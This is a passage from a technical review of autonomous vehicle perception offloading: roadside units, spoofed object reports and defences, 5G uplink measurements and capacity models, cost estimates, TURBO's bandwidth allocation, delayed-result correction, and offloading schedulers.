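Supporters of roadside units can point out that even a fast onboard computer cannot detect what a lorry hides from the car's sensors. One roadside unit can serve every equipped car that passes, and it can report pedestrians and cyclists who carry no radio. An authority can start with the most dangerous junctions, and sending a list of detected objects uses little radio capacity. Wu and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by the US road safety agency that connected vehicles could prevent up to 595,000 crashes a year. That estimate covers many kinds of vehicle communication, not just roadside perception.

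Opponents argue that a car has to drive safely where there is no roadside unit, so its maker must pay for a complete onboard system anyway. Waymo's cars already drive with one. Roadside sensors need cleaning, repair and realignment for many years, and a knock that turns a camera by one degree can make the reported position of every object wrong. Road authorities would pay for much of this work, while carmakers and their customers would get much of the benefit. After a crash caused by a wrong report, the carmaker, the road authority and the equipment supplier could each blame the others. *CoInfra* (2025), which presents a roadside system for bad weather, notes that relatively few studies address the practical problems of deployment.

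The opponents have a stronger case if the car would drive faster because of a roadside report. In the earlier example, a bend hides a broken-down lorry until a car at 60 mph has almost no time to react. If the car keeps its speed because a roadside unit reports a clear road, a missed lorry or a lost message could cause a crash. A car that slows for the bend anyway, and slows further if the unit reports a lorry, is no worse off when the unit fails. Used this way, roadside units can prevent crashes but can't make journeys faster, which weakens the financial case for building them. Safety rules on external data would have to treat these two uses differently.

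### False objects from an attacker

An attacker could report a pedestrian who doesn't exist to make cars brake, or suppress a report of a real one. The first defence is a digital signature with a certificate, which shows that an authorised sender produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way. A timestamp lets the receiver reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and sent again. But a signature doesn't show that a sensor detected the object, so an attacker who takes over an authorised roadside unit can sign false reports.

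The receiver can also check whether a report is plausible. An object that jumps ten metres between messages is suspicious, as is a car reported in a space that the receiver's own lidar shows to be empty. Other vehicles' reports can confirm or contradict the first one, although an attacker with several valid certificates could pose as several independent vehicles. These checks are easier with object lists than with features, because the receiver can't read the sender's claimed detections directly from feature values.

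Plausibility checks are weakest where a roadside unit is most useful, because if only one unit can see behind the lorry, no other source can confirm that a child is there. Requiring a second source would block many false reports but also discard the true warning. A car can instead slow down moderately in response to a single unconfirmed report, and brake hard only when its own sensors or another trusted source confirms the danger. The car is then already moving more slowly when the child comes into view, and a false report causes a few seconds' delay rather than a risk of a rear-end collision. To prevent an attacker from repeatedly slowing traffic this way, cars can report senders whose objects never appear, so that the authority can revoke those senders' certificates.

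## Checking network capacity and cost for a fleet

A mobile network that serves one test car well may not serve a whole fleet, because cars in the same place share uplink capacity. Before relying on offloading, a fleet operator has to measure the network performance that moving cars get and estimate how many cars each cell (the area one base station antenna covers) can carry. The operator can then compare the cost of offloading with that of a better onboard computer.

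### Speeds and delays on the road

*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* reports about six months of measurements from a car driving around central Minneapolis. Uploads averaged 47 Mbit/s with AT&T, 71.8 with Verizon and 77.7 with T-Mobile. Downloads were six to eight times as fast because operators set up their networks for phone users, who mostly download. The table compares these results with the 5G values that Parsa and colleagues list, and with road tests in Porto and Luxembourg.

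| | Listed value for 5G | Measured on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uplink speed | 10,000 Mbit/s | 174 Mbit/s (Minneapolis) |
| Typical uplink speed | 10–50 Mbit/s | 47–78 Mbit/s (Minneapolis), 26 Mbit/s (Porto) |
| Delay | 1–4 ms, radio link only | 37 ms round trip (Minneapolis), 47 ms (Luxembourg) |

Typical speeds are close to the listed range, but the peak speed is far below the listed peak. The two delay figures differ in scope because one covers only the radio link, while a frame also has to cross the operator's network and often the internet. Even under good conditions, this takes several times as long as the radio link. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (2025) found that the fastest 5% of 5G connections to a content delivery network took 15 to 22 ms.

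Schafhalter and colleagues cite measurements in which most of the round-trip time came from the hop between the base station and the operator's core network. An edge server beside the base station therefore saves little time if the data still has to pass through the core. The choice of operator also affects delay. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) estimates that a distant connection between two operators' networks adds 13 ms on average, but 99 ms for the slowest 1 in 10,000 messages.

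A "5G" symbol on the dashboard does not guarantee a shorter delay than 4G. In a stationary test, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measured a median delay from camera to remote screen of 202 ms on 4G and 190 ms on 5G, though the 5G network still used a 4G core. The network may also account for only part of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured 202 ms from camera to screen in Luxembourg, including a 47 ms network round trip.

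In Minneapolis, 0.5% of frames from a single compressed front camera took more than 100 ms to reach the server and be ready to view. At 30 frames a second, that is one late frame about every seven seconds. With three cameras, 13% of frames were late, or 3.6% with streaming software that lowers its data rate when the network is congested. Lidar scans took much longer, with a median of two seconds to arrive even after the researchers thinned the data from 277 to 51 Mbit/s.

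### Handovers and gaps in coverage

A handover transfers a moving car's connection from one cell to the next. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports 48,426 handovers on four long drives across the United States. On average, one occurred every 21 to 27 seconds of test time, depending on the operator. But the median gap was only three to seven seconds, so many handovers must come in bursts.

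Late results do the most harm when they come in bursts. In Minneapolis, an ordinary handover raised the network delay for a frame from 48 to 89 ms. When the car turned a corner, the network sometimes moved it to another cell and back within 15 seconds. Several handovers close together could cause delays of seconds, and some drops in uplink speed lasted more than 30 seconds. If 1% of results are late, a car may therefore get no useful remote results for an entire junction, rather than losing an occasional frame.

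Carlak, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *State Consistent Edge-enhanced Perception for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that network delays differed widely within Ann Arbor, Michigan. Delays reached 120 ms in a residential area, 900 ms on a drive that included a highway, and 1,000 ms on the university campus, where the connection sometimes failed completely because one intersection had poor coverage.

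5G coverage is improving, though unevenly. Ghoshal and colleagues drove from Los Angeles to Boston in 2022 and repeated the route in 2024. The share of time on 5G rose from 32% to 50% with AT&T, from 33% to 54% with Verizon and from 73% to 94% with T-Mobile. The density of base stations can differ widely between city and country, even within a small area. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) reports about 15 base stations per square kilometre in central Copenhagen, while on the forest route outside the city each operator had only one within two kilometres.

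Satellites do not easily fill the gaps because buildings and trees block their signals. In the city, Starlink and OneWeb were each unavailable 12 to 21% of the time, though using both together cut this to 2%.

A fleet operator needs to measure delay in drive tests on its own routes, including the junctions where cars turn, and can't rely on a coverage map instead. In *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared urban, suburban and rural 5G and concluded that signal strength alone does not predict delay or reliability.

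### Several cars in one cell

The Minneapolis team also had two vehicles upload lidar data at the same time. Each got about half as much radio capacity as one vehicle alone, and uploading the same recording took nearly 30 minutes instead of 15. A single car could therefore use almost all the uplink available to it. If T-Mobile's average of 77.7 Mbit/s is close to a cell's spare uplink capacity, the cell could support three cars uploading at 25 Mbit/s each.

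Uplink capacity is low partly because many 5G networks use the same frequencies for both directions and give most of the time slots to the downlink. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2023) modelled a motorway cell with the two most common slot arrangements, which give the uplink a fifth of the slots. Each car sent video from four cameras at 32 Mbit/s, and 99% of the data had to arrive within 100 ms. One car needed 60 MHz of radio spectrum, or 30 MHz if the uplink had half the slots.

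They then tried one car per kilometre of lane, or about ten cars in the cell. Neither common arrangement met the target, even with 100 MHz. An even split met it, but with twice as many cars, only 55% of the data arrived in time.

Reducing each car's video to 4.5 Mbit/s let ten cars share the cell in most arrangements. European trials had found that rate sufficient for a human remote driver, but a detector may need more detail to find distant pedestrians. Giving the uplink more slots doesn't require a new generation of equipment, since the 5G standard already allows it, but it takes capacity from phone users' downloads.

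### Three levels of offloading

Parsa and colleagues combine network capacity, server time and cost in a model of New York City. They consider three levels of offloading, in which the car sends compressed camera, lidar and radar data (raw-sensor), early image features (feature-level) or only scene tokens (query-level).

| Level | Uplink (Mbit/s) | Onboard TOPS, end-to-end model | Onboard TOPS, vision-language model | Onboard TOPS, vision-language-action model |
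|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything onboard | 0 | 85 | 1,235 | 3,000 |
| Raw-sensor | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Feature-level | 25 | 16 | 226 | 550 |
| Query-level | 3 | 82 | 1,194 | 2,900 |

The uplink figures are conservative for a camera-only fleet. At ten frames a second, six streams of the simulated video tested by Hawlader and colleagues would need about 5 Mbit/s, and their split BEVFormer model would need about 7 Mbit/s.

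Query-level offloading barely reduces the onboard compute needed for the largest model, since 2,900 of 3,000 TOPS stay in the car. But because the server generates the tokens, the car could use much slower memory, a benefit that TOPS doesn't measure.

### The capacity sum for New York

New York has about 2.2 million registered vehicles and about 10,000 cell sites, and the model treats each site as one cell. If 10% of the vehicles offload and 45% of those are driving at once, the average load is

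220,000 × 0.45 / 10,000 = 9.9 cars per cell

In the model, a 5G cell has 50 MHz of uplink bandwidth and each hertz carries 5 bits per second, for a total of 250 Mbit/s. That is enough for ten cars at 25 Mbit/s or two at 100 Mbit/s, so a cell has barely enough capacity for feature-level offloading. Interference between cars reduces this capacity slightly. After accounting for it, Parsa and colleagues find that 5G could support feature-level offloading for about 9% of the city's vehicles and raw-sensor offloading for about 2%.

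Even these limits seem optimistic. If a cell could provide only the 77.7 Mbit/s measured in Minneapolis, it would carry three cars instead of nine or ten, and the limit for feature-level offloading would fall to about 3% of vehicles. The model also assumes that cars can use a cell's entire uplink, leaving nothing for phones. However, the real figure could be higher where a site has several cells or the fleet uses several operators.

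### Why delay climbs before a cell is full

When several cars send frames at the same moment, they have to share the radio link, and each frame takes longer. Parsa and colleagues estimate the average extra delay as

extra delay = (S / C) × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the size of a frame, C is the cell's capacity and ρ is the share of that capacity in use. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the delay grows without limit. They also give an upper bound on the chance that the extra delay exceeds a time t:

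probability ≤ ρ / (1 − ρ) × e^(−(1 − ρ) × t × C / S)

The table applies both formulas to a cell with the 700 Mbit/s assumed for 5G-Advanced, the upgraded version of 5G. Each car sends ten 2.5-megabit frames per second. The calculation leaves out interference, which would make the delays longer.

| Cars in the cell | Capacity in use (%) | Average extra delay (ms) | Slowest 1 in 100,000 (ms, upper bound) |
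|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 0.8 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 2 | 61 |
| 20 | 71 | 9 | 155 |
| 25 | 89 | 30 | 454 |
| 27 | 96 | 96 | 1,481 |

With 10 cars, the average extra delay is negligible, but the slowest frames use up 61 ms of a 100 ms deadline. With 20 cars, the slowest frames miss the deadline even though more than a quarter of the capacity is unused.

These formulas assume random arrivals, as does the queueing formula in the braking study by Sharma and colleagues. If frames were all the same size and came at regular intervals, and the radio speed never changed, a frame from one of ten cars would wait at most about 32 ms, the time the cell takes to send the other nine. In practice, frame sizes and radio speeds vary, so the true tail delay probably lies between the two estimates, or above both during a bad handover.

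Parsa and colleagues say that peak cells may also see three to five times the average load. With an average of ten cars per cell, that would be 30 to 50 cars, which need 750 to 1,250 Mbit/s for feature-level offloading. A 5G-Advanced cell could not carry that much traffic even if the data had no deadline. These busy cells also cover the junctions where a car has most to watch for. A fleet operator can look for such places by driving several cars through the same junction at rush hour while all of them upload data.

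### Results under 100 ms and 300 ms

The New York study tests 1,296 combinations of model, offloading level, network generation, fleet size and share of cars driving, with 432 for each type of model. The network has enough uplink capacity in 984 of them. The table shows how many of those 984 also meet each deadline in all but 1 in 100,000 cases with 2026 server chips.

| Type of model | Meets 100 ms | Meets 300 ms |
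|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | 283 | 307 |
| Vision-language model | 204 | 303 |
| Vision-language-action model | 0 | 293 |
| All | 487 | 903 |

These counts do not show how likely offloading is to work, because a third of the combinations assume 6G and some involve only 0.1% of the city's vehicles.

The network is the main obstacle for the smaller models, but for the vision-language-action model it is computing time, since a result takes at least 132 ms even on an empty network. Parsa and colleagues expect faster chips to bring this minimum below 100 ms in 2027. The model would then meet the deadline in 119 combinations in 2028 and 204 in 2030.

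With about ten cars per cell, feature-level offloading is expected to meet the 100 ms deadline by about 2028 on 6G, but not on 5G-Advanced in any year studied.

Storing the vision-language-action model's weights with 8 bits instead of 16 would save about 57 ms, by the study's estimate, and generating the whole trajectory at once would save more. Either change could bring the model within the 100 ms deadline several years earlier.

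### What 5G-Advanced and 6G are expected to add

The study's 5G-Advanced figures are targets from the industry's standards, and its 6G figures are goals set by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

| | 5G | 5G-Advanced | 6G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplink speed for an ordinary user (Mbit/s) | 10–50 | 50–200 | 1,000 or more |
| Radio delay (ms) | 1–4 | under 1 | 0.1 |
| Uplink spectrum per cell (MHz) | 50 | 100 | 400 |
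| Bits per second per hertz | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Resulting cell capacity (Mbit/s) | 250 | 700 | 8,000 |

In this model, a 6G cell carries 32 times as much data as a 5G cell because it has eight times the spectrum and carries four times as much data per hertz. At a quarter of that capacity, it would still serve 80 cars at 25 Mbit/s each. But a fleet operator deciding today should plan with measured 5G speeds, because the peak speeds promised for 5G were also far above those measured in Minneapolis.

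The chip forecasts are uncertain too. Across four NVIDIA chips released between 2020 and 2025, computing speed grew by 64% a year and memory bandwidth by 31%. Parsa and colleagues extend these trends but assume that both growth rates will gradually slow.

### The yearly cost of onboard and remote computing

Parsa and colleagues estimate that onboard hardware costs $400 per vehicle per year for an end-to-end model, $1,000 for a vision-language model and $8,500 for a vision-language-action model. For the highest figure, they assume a workstation graphics card in every car. They estimate that a server chip costs $10,000 a year, and several cars can take turns using it.

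The benefit of sharing server chips among cars depends on the model. An end-to-end model needs about 1 ms of server time per frame, so one chip could serve up to 100 driving cars at ten frames a second. A vision-language-action model needs about 145 ms, so each driving car occupies 1.45 chips. With 20% spare capacity to prevent queues, that costs about $17,400 a year for each driving car.

For the larger model, offloading saves money only because parked cars need no server. Feature-level offloading avoids about $6,900 of onboard hardware. If cars drive 5% of the time, the server chips cost about $870 per registered car, so offloading is far cheaper. At 65%, the chips cost about $11,300, so onboard computing is cheaper. The two cost the same at about 40%, excluding server sites and the network, for which the study's list of inputs gives no dollar amounts.

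Schafhalter and colleagues instead estimate the hourly cost of remote computing for one car at $5.27, made up of $2.49 to rent an H100 chip and $2.78 for mobile data at 100 Mbit/s. The data estimate uses prices from the cheapest tenth of countries. At the US retail price of $0.75 per gigabyte, the same data costs $33.76 an hour. The table converts these figures into yearly costs, assuming 438 hours of driving for a private car and 5,694 hours for a robotaxi.

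| What the operator pays for | Cost per hour | Private car, driven 5% of the time | Robotaxi, active 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented H100 only | $2.49 | $1,100 | $14,200 |
| H100 and cheap data, 100 Mbit/s | $5.27 | $2,300 | $30,000 |
| H100 and US retail data, 25 Mbit/s | $10.93 | $4,800 | $62,000 |
| H100 and US retail data, 100 Mbit/s | $36.25 | $15,900 | $206,000 |

Most of the difference between the two studies comes from data prices. Parsa and colleagues include the cost of carrying data between base stations and servers, but not what a mobile operator would charge for the radio link. Schafhalter and colleagues use consumer prices and expect a fleet to negotiate much lower ones. They describe China as a cheap market, but their table lists data there at $12.28 an hour.

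Renting a whole H100 for each car also costs more than sharing one among several cars, at least for small models. Sharing saves little for a vision-language-action model that fully uses more than one chip.

### Which fleets might gain

Private cars gain most from remote computing, but the server operator must have enough chips for rush hour, when far more than 5% of cars may be on the road. If three times the average number are driving, the $870 rises to about $2,600. The New York comparison also leaves out an onboard fallback and electricity, which would reduce the saving further. Parsa and colleagues estimate that electricity adds 5 to 12% to the cloud cost.

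The comparison also assumes that the carmaker would otherwise install $8,500 of hardware a year in each car. The carmaker could instead train a smaller model to run on a $1,000 computer. Offloading would then save little on hardware, so it would be worth its cost only if it improved driving enough. The case for offloading is even weaker for a robotaxi in service most of the day, where a good onboard computer is usually cheaper.

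Fleets could cut costs by offloading only in difficult conditions, such as bad weather or busy city streets, as Schafhalter and colleagues suggest. If a private car in the United States offloaded for a tenth of its driving time, the yearly cost at 100 Mbit/s would fall from $15,900 to about $1,600. However, the network would have to work well in those conditions, and cells are most likely to be full at busy city junctions.

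Older cars may be the best candidates for offloading. The average car in the United States is 12.5 years old, and many owners never bring theirs in for upgrades. Schafhalter and colleagues note that only 52 to 64% of recalled cars get repaired, even though the repair is free. Offloading could give older cars a better perception model without a workshop visit, if their radios are good enough.

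## Deciding at each moment what to offload

A mobile connection can change within seconds, so a car that offloads has to keep choosing which tasks to send and which remote model to use for each. TURBO, a system by Schafhalter and colleagues, measures the connection, works out which remote models can still meet the deadline, and picks the combination with the highest average accuracy.

### The minimum bandwidth for a remote model

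The round trip and the remote computer's work use up part of the deadline, and the upload has to fit into what remains. The minimum bandwidth is therefore

b_min = S / (t_deadline − t_exec − t_RTT)

where S is the size of the data. TURBO allows 150 ms for object detection. EfficientDet-D4 takes 45 ms on an H100, so with a 20 ms round trip, 85 ms remain for the upload. An uncompressed 59-megabit image needs 59 / 0.085, or about 690 Mbit/s. A compressed image of 19 kilobytes (0.152 megabits) needs only about 2 Mbit/s. Compression takes time too, but even if it used up 20 ms, the requirement would rise only to 2.3 Mbit/s.

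The table shows the formula's results for the other detectors. The last column is for a car that shrinks each image to the size the model needs before sending it.

| EfficientDet model | Time on Orin (ms) | Time on H100 (ms) | Longest usable round trip (ms) | Original image (Mbit/s) | Resized image (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 136 | 32 | – | Runs onboard | Runs onboard |
| D2 | 186 | 35 | 115 | 620 | 163 |
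| D4 | 548 | 45 | 105 | 690 | 336 |
| D6 | 1,387 | 72 | 78 | 1,020 | 1,010 |
| D7x | 2,363 | 116 | 34 | 4,210 | Too late |

If the round trip is longer than the limit in the fourth column, no amount of bandwidth helps. The largest models leave the least time to spare, so they become unusable first when the network slows down.

*Managing Bandwidth* (2024), which argued for this kind of offloading before TURBO, gives more favourable times. With 200 Mbit/s and a 12 ms round trip, it gives 117 ms for EfficientDet-D5 to return a result. This time is possible only if the upload is about a fifth the size of the model's uncompressed input, which would take almost 200 ms to send.

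### Sharing bandwidth among cameras

For each task, TURBO builds a utility curve, which shows the accuracy the task can reach with a given amount of bandwidth. The curve starts at the onboard model's accuracy, stays flat until there is enough bandwidth for the first remote model, then jumps to that model's accuracy. It keeps rising in steps like this, so extra bandwidth adds no accuracy unless it is enough to reach the next step.

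Suppose three cameras share 100 Mbit/s. A medium-sized remote model needs 40 Mbit/s per camera and would add 6 points of accuracy for the front camera, 5 for the left and 3 for the right. A large remote model would add 9 points for the front camera but needs 80 Mbit/s, which leaves too little for the other cameras to use either model. An equal split gives each camera 33 Mbit/s, so none can use a remote model. The best choice is the medium model for the front and left cameras, which gains 11 points and leaves 20 Mbit/s unused.

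With more cameras and models, TURBO finds the best choice with an integer program, an optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Let x(s,m) be 1 if task s uses model m and 0 otherwise, let a(s,m) be the model's accuracy and b(s,m) its minimum bandwidth. The program is

maximise Σ x(s,m) × a(s,m), subject to Σ x(s,m) × b(s,m) ≤ B

with exactly one model for each task. B is the available bandwidth, and onboard models have a b of zero. The car solves this every 500 ms, which takes 14 ms on average and took at most 23 ms on the test drive. A developer can also give some tasks more weight than others, for example the front camera, but Schafhalter and colleagues weighted all tasks equally in their tests.

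### The onboard model that always runs

TURBO's local fallback processes every frame, even when the car expects a remote result. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026) describes an alternative that starts the local services only after detecting a safety problem, and shuts down the remote ones at the same time. Until then, the onboard computer is free for other work, but the car has to wait for the local services to start just when it needs them. Running local and remote services in parallel avoids this wait, but doesn't by itself make the car safe.

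The parallel model saves no onboard computing, and in TURBO the onboard detector has little time to spare. EfficientDet-D1 takes 136 of the 150 ms available for a single image. If five cameras shared one Orin that processed their images one after another, inference alone would take 590 ms. Schafhalter and colleagues assume the car has enough computing power for its onboard models, and note that compilers could make the models faster. If a compiler cut EfficientDet-D2's time by a fifth, that model could run onboard too, which would reduce the benefit of offloading.

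### TURBO's gains in simulation and on the road

The simulation used Waymo recordings from five cameras and added a sixth task, motion prediction, with a 250 ms deadline. TURBO could choose from 35 versions of the detection task, which combined different models and kinds of compression. The test drive used a Ford Explorer with three webcams, a laptop and a mobile hotspot. A person drove the car, and TURBO only processed the images.

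| | Simulation | Test drive |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five cameras and motion prediction | Three cameras |
| Round-trip time | 20 ms | About 60 ms (5th percentile) to hundreds of ms (95th) |
| Uplink bandwidth | Steady, tested at many levels | 0.8 to 56 Mbit/s (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Distance to server | Within 500 km | 600 miles (970 km) |
| Requests returned | – | 88% |
| Gain in average accuracy | Up to 15.6 points | 4.1 points |

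The 88% and the 4.1 points come from a favourable five-minute stretch of a two-hour drive, while the network figures cover the whole drive. Schafhalter and colleagues don't report the accuracy gain over the full two hours, which was presumably smaller.

Motion prediction accounts for about 3 points of the 15.6-point average gain in simulation, because the remote model raises the score on this one of six tasks from 0.22 to 0.40. It is also the easiest task to offload, because the vehicle sends the positions of road users instead of images, at most about 146 kilobits in 99% of cases. The test drive didn't include motion prediction.

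The rest of the gain depends on sharing bandwidth well. When every task used a single remote model and received an equal share of the bandwidth, the cameras gained nothing until the connection was well above 2,000 Mbit/s. With several models to choose from and the bandwidth still split equally, the cameras began to gain at 980 Mbit/s. This matches the earlier table, since a sixth of 980 Mbit/s is 163 Mbit/s, just enough for EfficientDet-D2 with resized images. With unequal shares and compression, TURBO gained up to 10 points at 150 Mbit/s.

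Long round trips explain much of the smaller gain on the road. Even the fastest 5% took about 60 ms, which rules out EfficientDet-D7x and leaves D6 less than 20 ms for the upload. During the five minutes, the front camera used a remote model 76% of the time, the left camera 86% and the right camera never. The average is 54%, so the overall gain of 4.1 points corresponds to roughly 7.6 points while a remote model was in use. The 4.1-point figure seems to be based on the models' accuracy on Waymo recordings, adjusted for late results, and not on labelled objects from the drive.

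The right camera received no upgrades because it sees fewer cars where traffic drives on the right, so a better model raises its average score less. But that camera covers the nearest kerb, where a pedestrian might step out. Before using TURBO in traffic, a developer would need to choose weights that reflect such risks.

The drive used 105.6 megabytes of data in those five minutes, an average of 2.8 Mbit/s. At the US retail price in the cost comparison, that costs about $1 an hour, compared with more than $30 for a constant 100 Mbit/s. Heavy compression can therefore make offloading affordable, though this drive offloaded data from only two cameras at a time.

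Schafhalter and colleagues also tested whether TURBO should update its utility curves as the scene changes. With 250 Mbit/s, fixed curves gave a median gain of about 9.5 points over the onboard models. Updating the curves every 20 frames raised this to 10.5, and knowing every model's accuracy on each frame in advance raised it to 11.3. The test used labelled recordings, whereas a car on the road doesn't know which detections are correct. The researchers suggest occasionally uploading high-quality images when bandwidth is available, running all the models on them and comparing the results with the best model's.

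### Correcting late results

TURBO assigns zero value to late results, but a detection from 300 ms ago can still reveal a vehicle that the onboard model missed, as long as the car accounts for how far that vehicle has moved since.

Carlak and colleagues correct for this delay. The car's tracker stores the onboard detections and its estimate of the other vehicle's position and speed for each recent frame. When a remote result arrives, the tracker goes back to its estimate for the matching frame and corrects it with the remote detection. It then replays the onboard detections from all later frames to bring the estimate up to the present.

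Suppose the onboard model put an approaching car at 30 metres, and 300 ms later a remote result for the same frame puts it at 33 metres. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, it has shrunk by 3 metres since that frame, so by the remote result the car is now 30 metres away. The tracker goes back to the original frame, moves its estimate towards 33 metres, and then subtracts the 3 metres to bring it up to date. It also replays the onboard detections made since that frame, which may pull the estimate slightly off.

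The tracker is a particle filter, which represents the uncertainty with about 500 guesses at the vehicle's position and speed. It moves each guess forward in time, gives more weight to those that fit the new detection and averages them. It can also run on the onboard detections alone, so the car never waits for the network, and the average response time was 48 ms.

Carlak and colleagues tested this with two cars in and around Ann Arbor, using precise satellite positioning to check the results. On a closed road with good coverage, the remote detector first found the other car at 70 metres on average, compared with 40 metres for the onboard one. At a closing speed of 50 mph, the extra 30 metres give the driver or planner 1.3 more seconds.

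On the residential route, where delays were fairly short, correcting the remote results made little difference to most measurements, but the largest errors were 1.5 times as big without correction. On the highway route, errors in the worst tenth of cases were at least twice as big without correction. On the university campus, the largest errors were at least four times as big without it.

The onboard computer was a laptop with a weak graphics card that ran the full detector at only 3.9 frames a second, so the comparison with a small onboard model is weak evidence about a current car. The tracker also assumes that the other vehicle keeps a roughly constant speed between frames. The stored history is still useful because it can keep an object that only the remote model detects, such as a distant pedestrian, on the car's list when a remote result is late.

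### Predicting the delay

TURBO updates its choice every 500 ms and depends on the connection staying roughly the same between updates. A car at 60 mph travels 13 metres in that time. If bandwidth falls before the next update, results arrive late, and if it rises, the car leaves some of it unused. An earlier version of the work, *Bandwidth Allocation for Cloud-Augmented Autonomous Driving* (Schafhalter, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2025), recommends cautious estimates or short-term predictions of 5G performance.

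Reserving more time for unexpected delays requires little extra bandwidth if the image is compressed. If the car holds back another 30 ms of the deadline, the bandwidth EfficientDet-D4 needs rises from 1.8 to 2.8 Mbit/s for the 19-kilobyte compressed image, and from about 690 to 1,070 Mbit/s for an uncompressed image.

In *Closing the Loop*, Dettinger, Weiß and Weyrich (2026) used a small neural network to predict how long each of six servers in Stuttgart and Mannheim would take to return a result, based on the last 15 measurements and other information such as signal strength. After every 200 new measurements from a server, the system adjusted part of the network to match them. The first adjustment cut the average error from 1,151 to 568 ms for one of the worst servers, and from 431 to 182 ms for one of the best.

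These errors are still too large for a 100 ms deadline. Depending on the server, 27 to 79% of predictions were wrong by more than 100 ms. Most of the uncertainty came from the servers. For five of the six, the predicted processing time was off by more than 100 ms in 32 to 73% of cases, while the predicted transmission time was off by that much in at most 2.5%. Reserving computing capacity for vehicles may therefore help more than improving the predictions. But the vehicle was simulated, so the test didn't include a moving car's radio link.

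The adjustments were also slow. The simulated vehicle made two requests every five seconds, so collecting 200 measurements would take more than eight minutes even if every request went to the same server. By then a real car could be several cells away. A fleet could pool its measurements and adjust the predictions much sooner.

### Learned schedulers

When many vehicles share servers, sending one task now can delay a later one. Researchers often use reinforcement learning to decide what to offload. The software tries different choices in simulation, receives a reward or penalty for each, and learns which choices bring the most reward over time. *Video Object Recognition in Mobile Edge Networks* (2025) uses it to decide, for each frame, whether a traffic camera should send the image to a server for detection or follow known objects with a simple onboard tracker. Its tests used Raspberry Pi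 computers as the cameras.

Few studies check how close a learned scheduler comes to the best possible one. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru, 2026) does this with four simulated systems small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. The tasks were generic connected-device tasks with varying deadlines and penalties for missing them. In the smallest system, the learned schedulers' costs were 9 to 11% above the minimum. In the three larger ones, they were 41 to 76% above it, and a carefully tuned fixed rule beat the average learned scheduler. Training ten times longer did not close the gap.

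A poorly chosen reward can do even more harm. When every missed deadline carried the same penalty, costs were 65 to 118% above the minimum, even for a scheduler that had learned perfectly. In a car, such a reward would penalize a late pedestrian detection as much as a late reading of a parking sign. According to Golla and colleagues, one published scheduler for vehicles uses the same penalty for all types of task.

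Separate penalties can still distort the relative importance of tasks if the scheduler also earns a bonus for each task it finishes on time. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing an urgent task and 2 for missing a less urgent one, and the bonus is 1. A miss also loses the bonus, so the total losses are 11 and 3. The urgent task then counts only about 3.7 times as much as the other, instead of five times.

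Tajallifar, Zorba and colleagues (2026), in *Open RAN-Based Mixed-Timescale and Robust Task Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing*, avoid learned schedulers because these can be unstable or fail in new conditions. Their method reserves enough server capacity for the most data each vehicle is expected to send. It then adjusts how much of each task to offload, and changes the radio bandwidth every few milliseconds. In simulation, every task met its deadline while demand stayed within the expected range, but up to half missed it when planning did not account for uncertainty in demand. The guarantee does not hold outside that range, so an operator has to set the range from measurements of busy traffic.

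For a single car with a few cameras, TURBO's integer program finds the best choice in milliseconds, so learning would add little. Learning is more likely to help when queues form on shared servers, but an operator should first compare it with a tuned rule, and with the exact optimum in a small version of the system.

### A small model that reacts and a large one that reasons

A dual-system design can run a small model in the car for immediate reactions and a large model on a server for decisions that allow more time, such as how to get past roadworks.

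Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TALSC*, timed a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on a workstation card, which stood in for the car's computer, and one with 72 billion on a commercial cloud service, which stood in for an edge server. For L image tokens and K tokens of output, the computing times in milliseconds were

local: 122 + 0.285 × L + 66.1 × K

remote: 933 + 0.262 × L + 50.0 × K

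The remote model starts about 811 ms behind but saves 16.1 ms on each output token, so it catches up after about 50 tokens. By then almost 3.5 seconds have passed. The table uses 120 image tokens, and its last column adds the time to upload them at 30 Mbit/s.

| Output tokens | Local 3B model (s) | Remote 72B model (s) | Remote model with upload (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
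| 50 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The local model is therefore much faster for a short warning. The crossover point would differ in practice, because a dedicated server might start sooner than a public cloud service and a car's computer might be slower than the workstation card.

The upload is slow because the car sends image tokens of 131 kilobits each. The most detailed setting uses 480 tokens, or 63 megabits, which is slightly more than an uncompressed Waymo frame. Sending a compressed image and converting it to tokens on the server would usually be much faster.

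The remote model is useful because it is more accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested both models on identifying which of ten types of object were present in nuScenes images. With fresh images, the best scores were 0.70 for the large remote model and 0.63 for the small onboard one, and both fell as the images got older. The researchers' scheduler weighs this loss against the benefit of the larger model. It also keeps a running total of how far the car has exceeded its bandwidth allowance, and the higher that total, the higher the expected accuracy it requires before using the remote model. If the reported 12.6% improvement over the next-best method is a percentage of the gap between the two models' best scores, the actual gain is less than 0.01.

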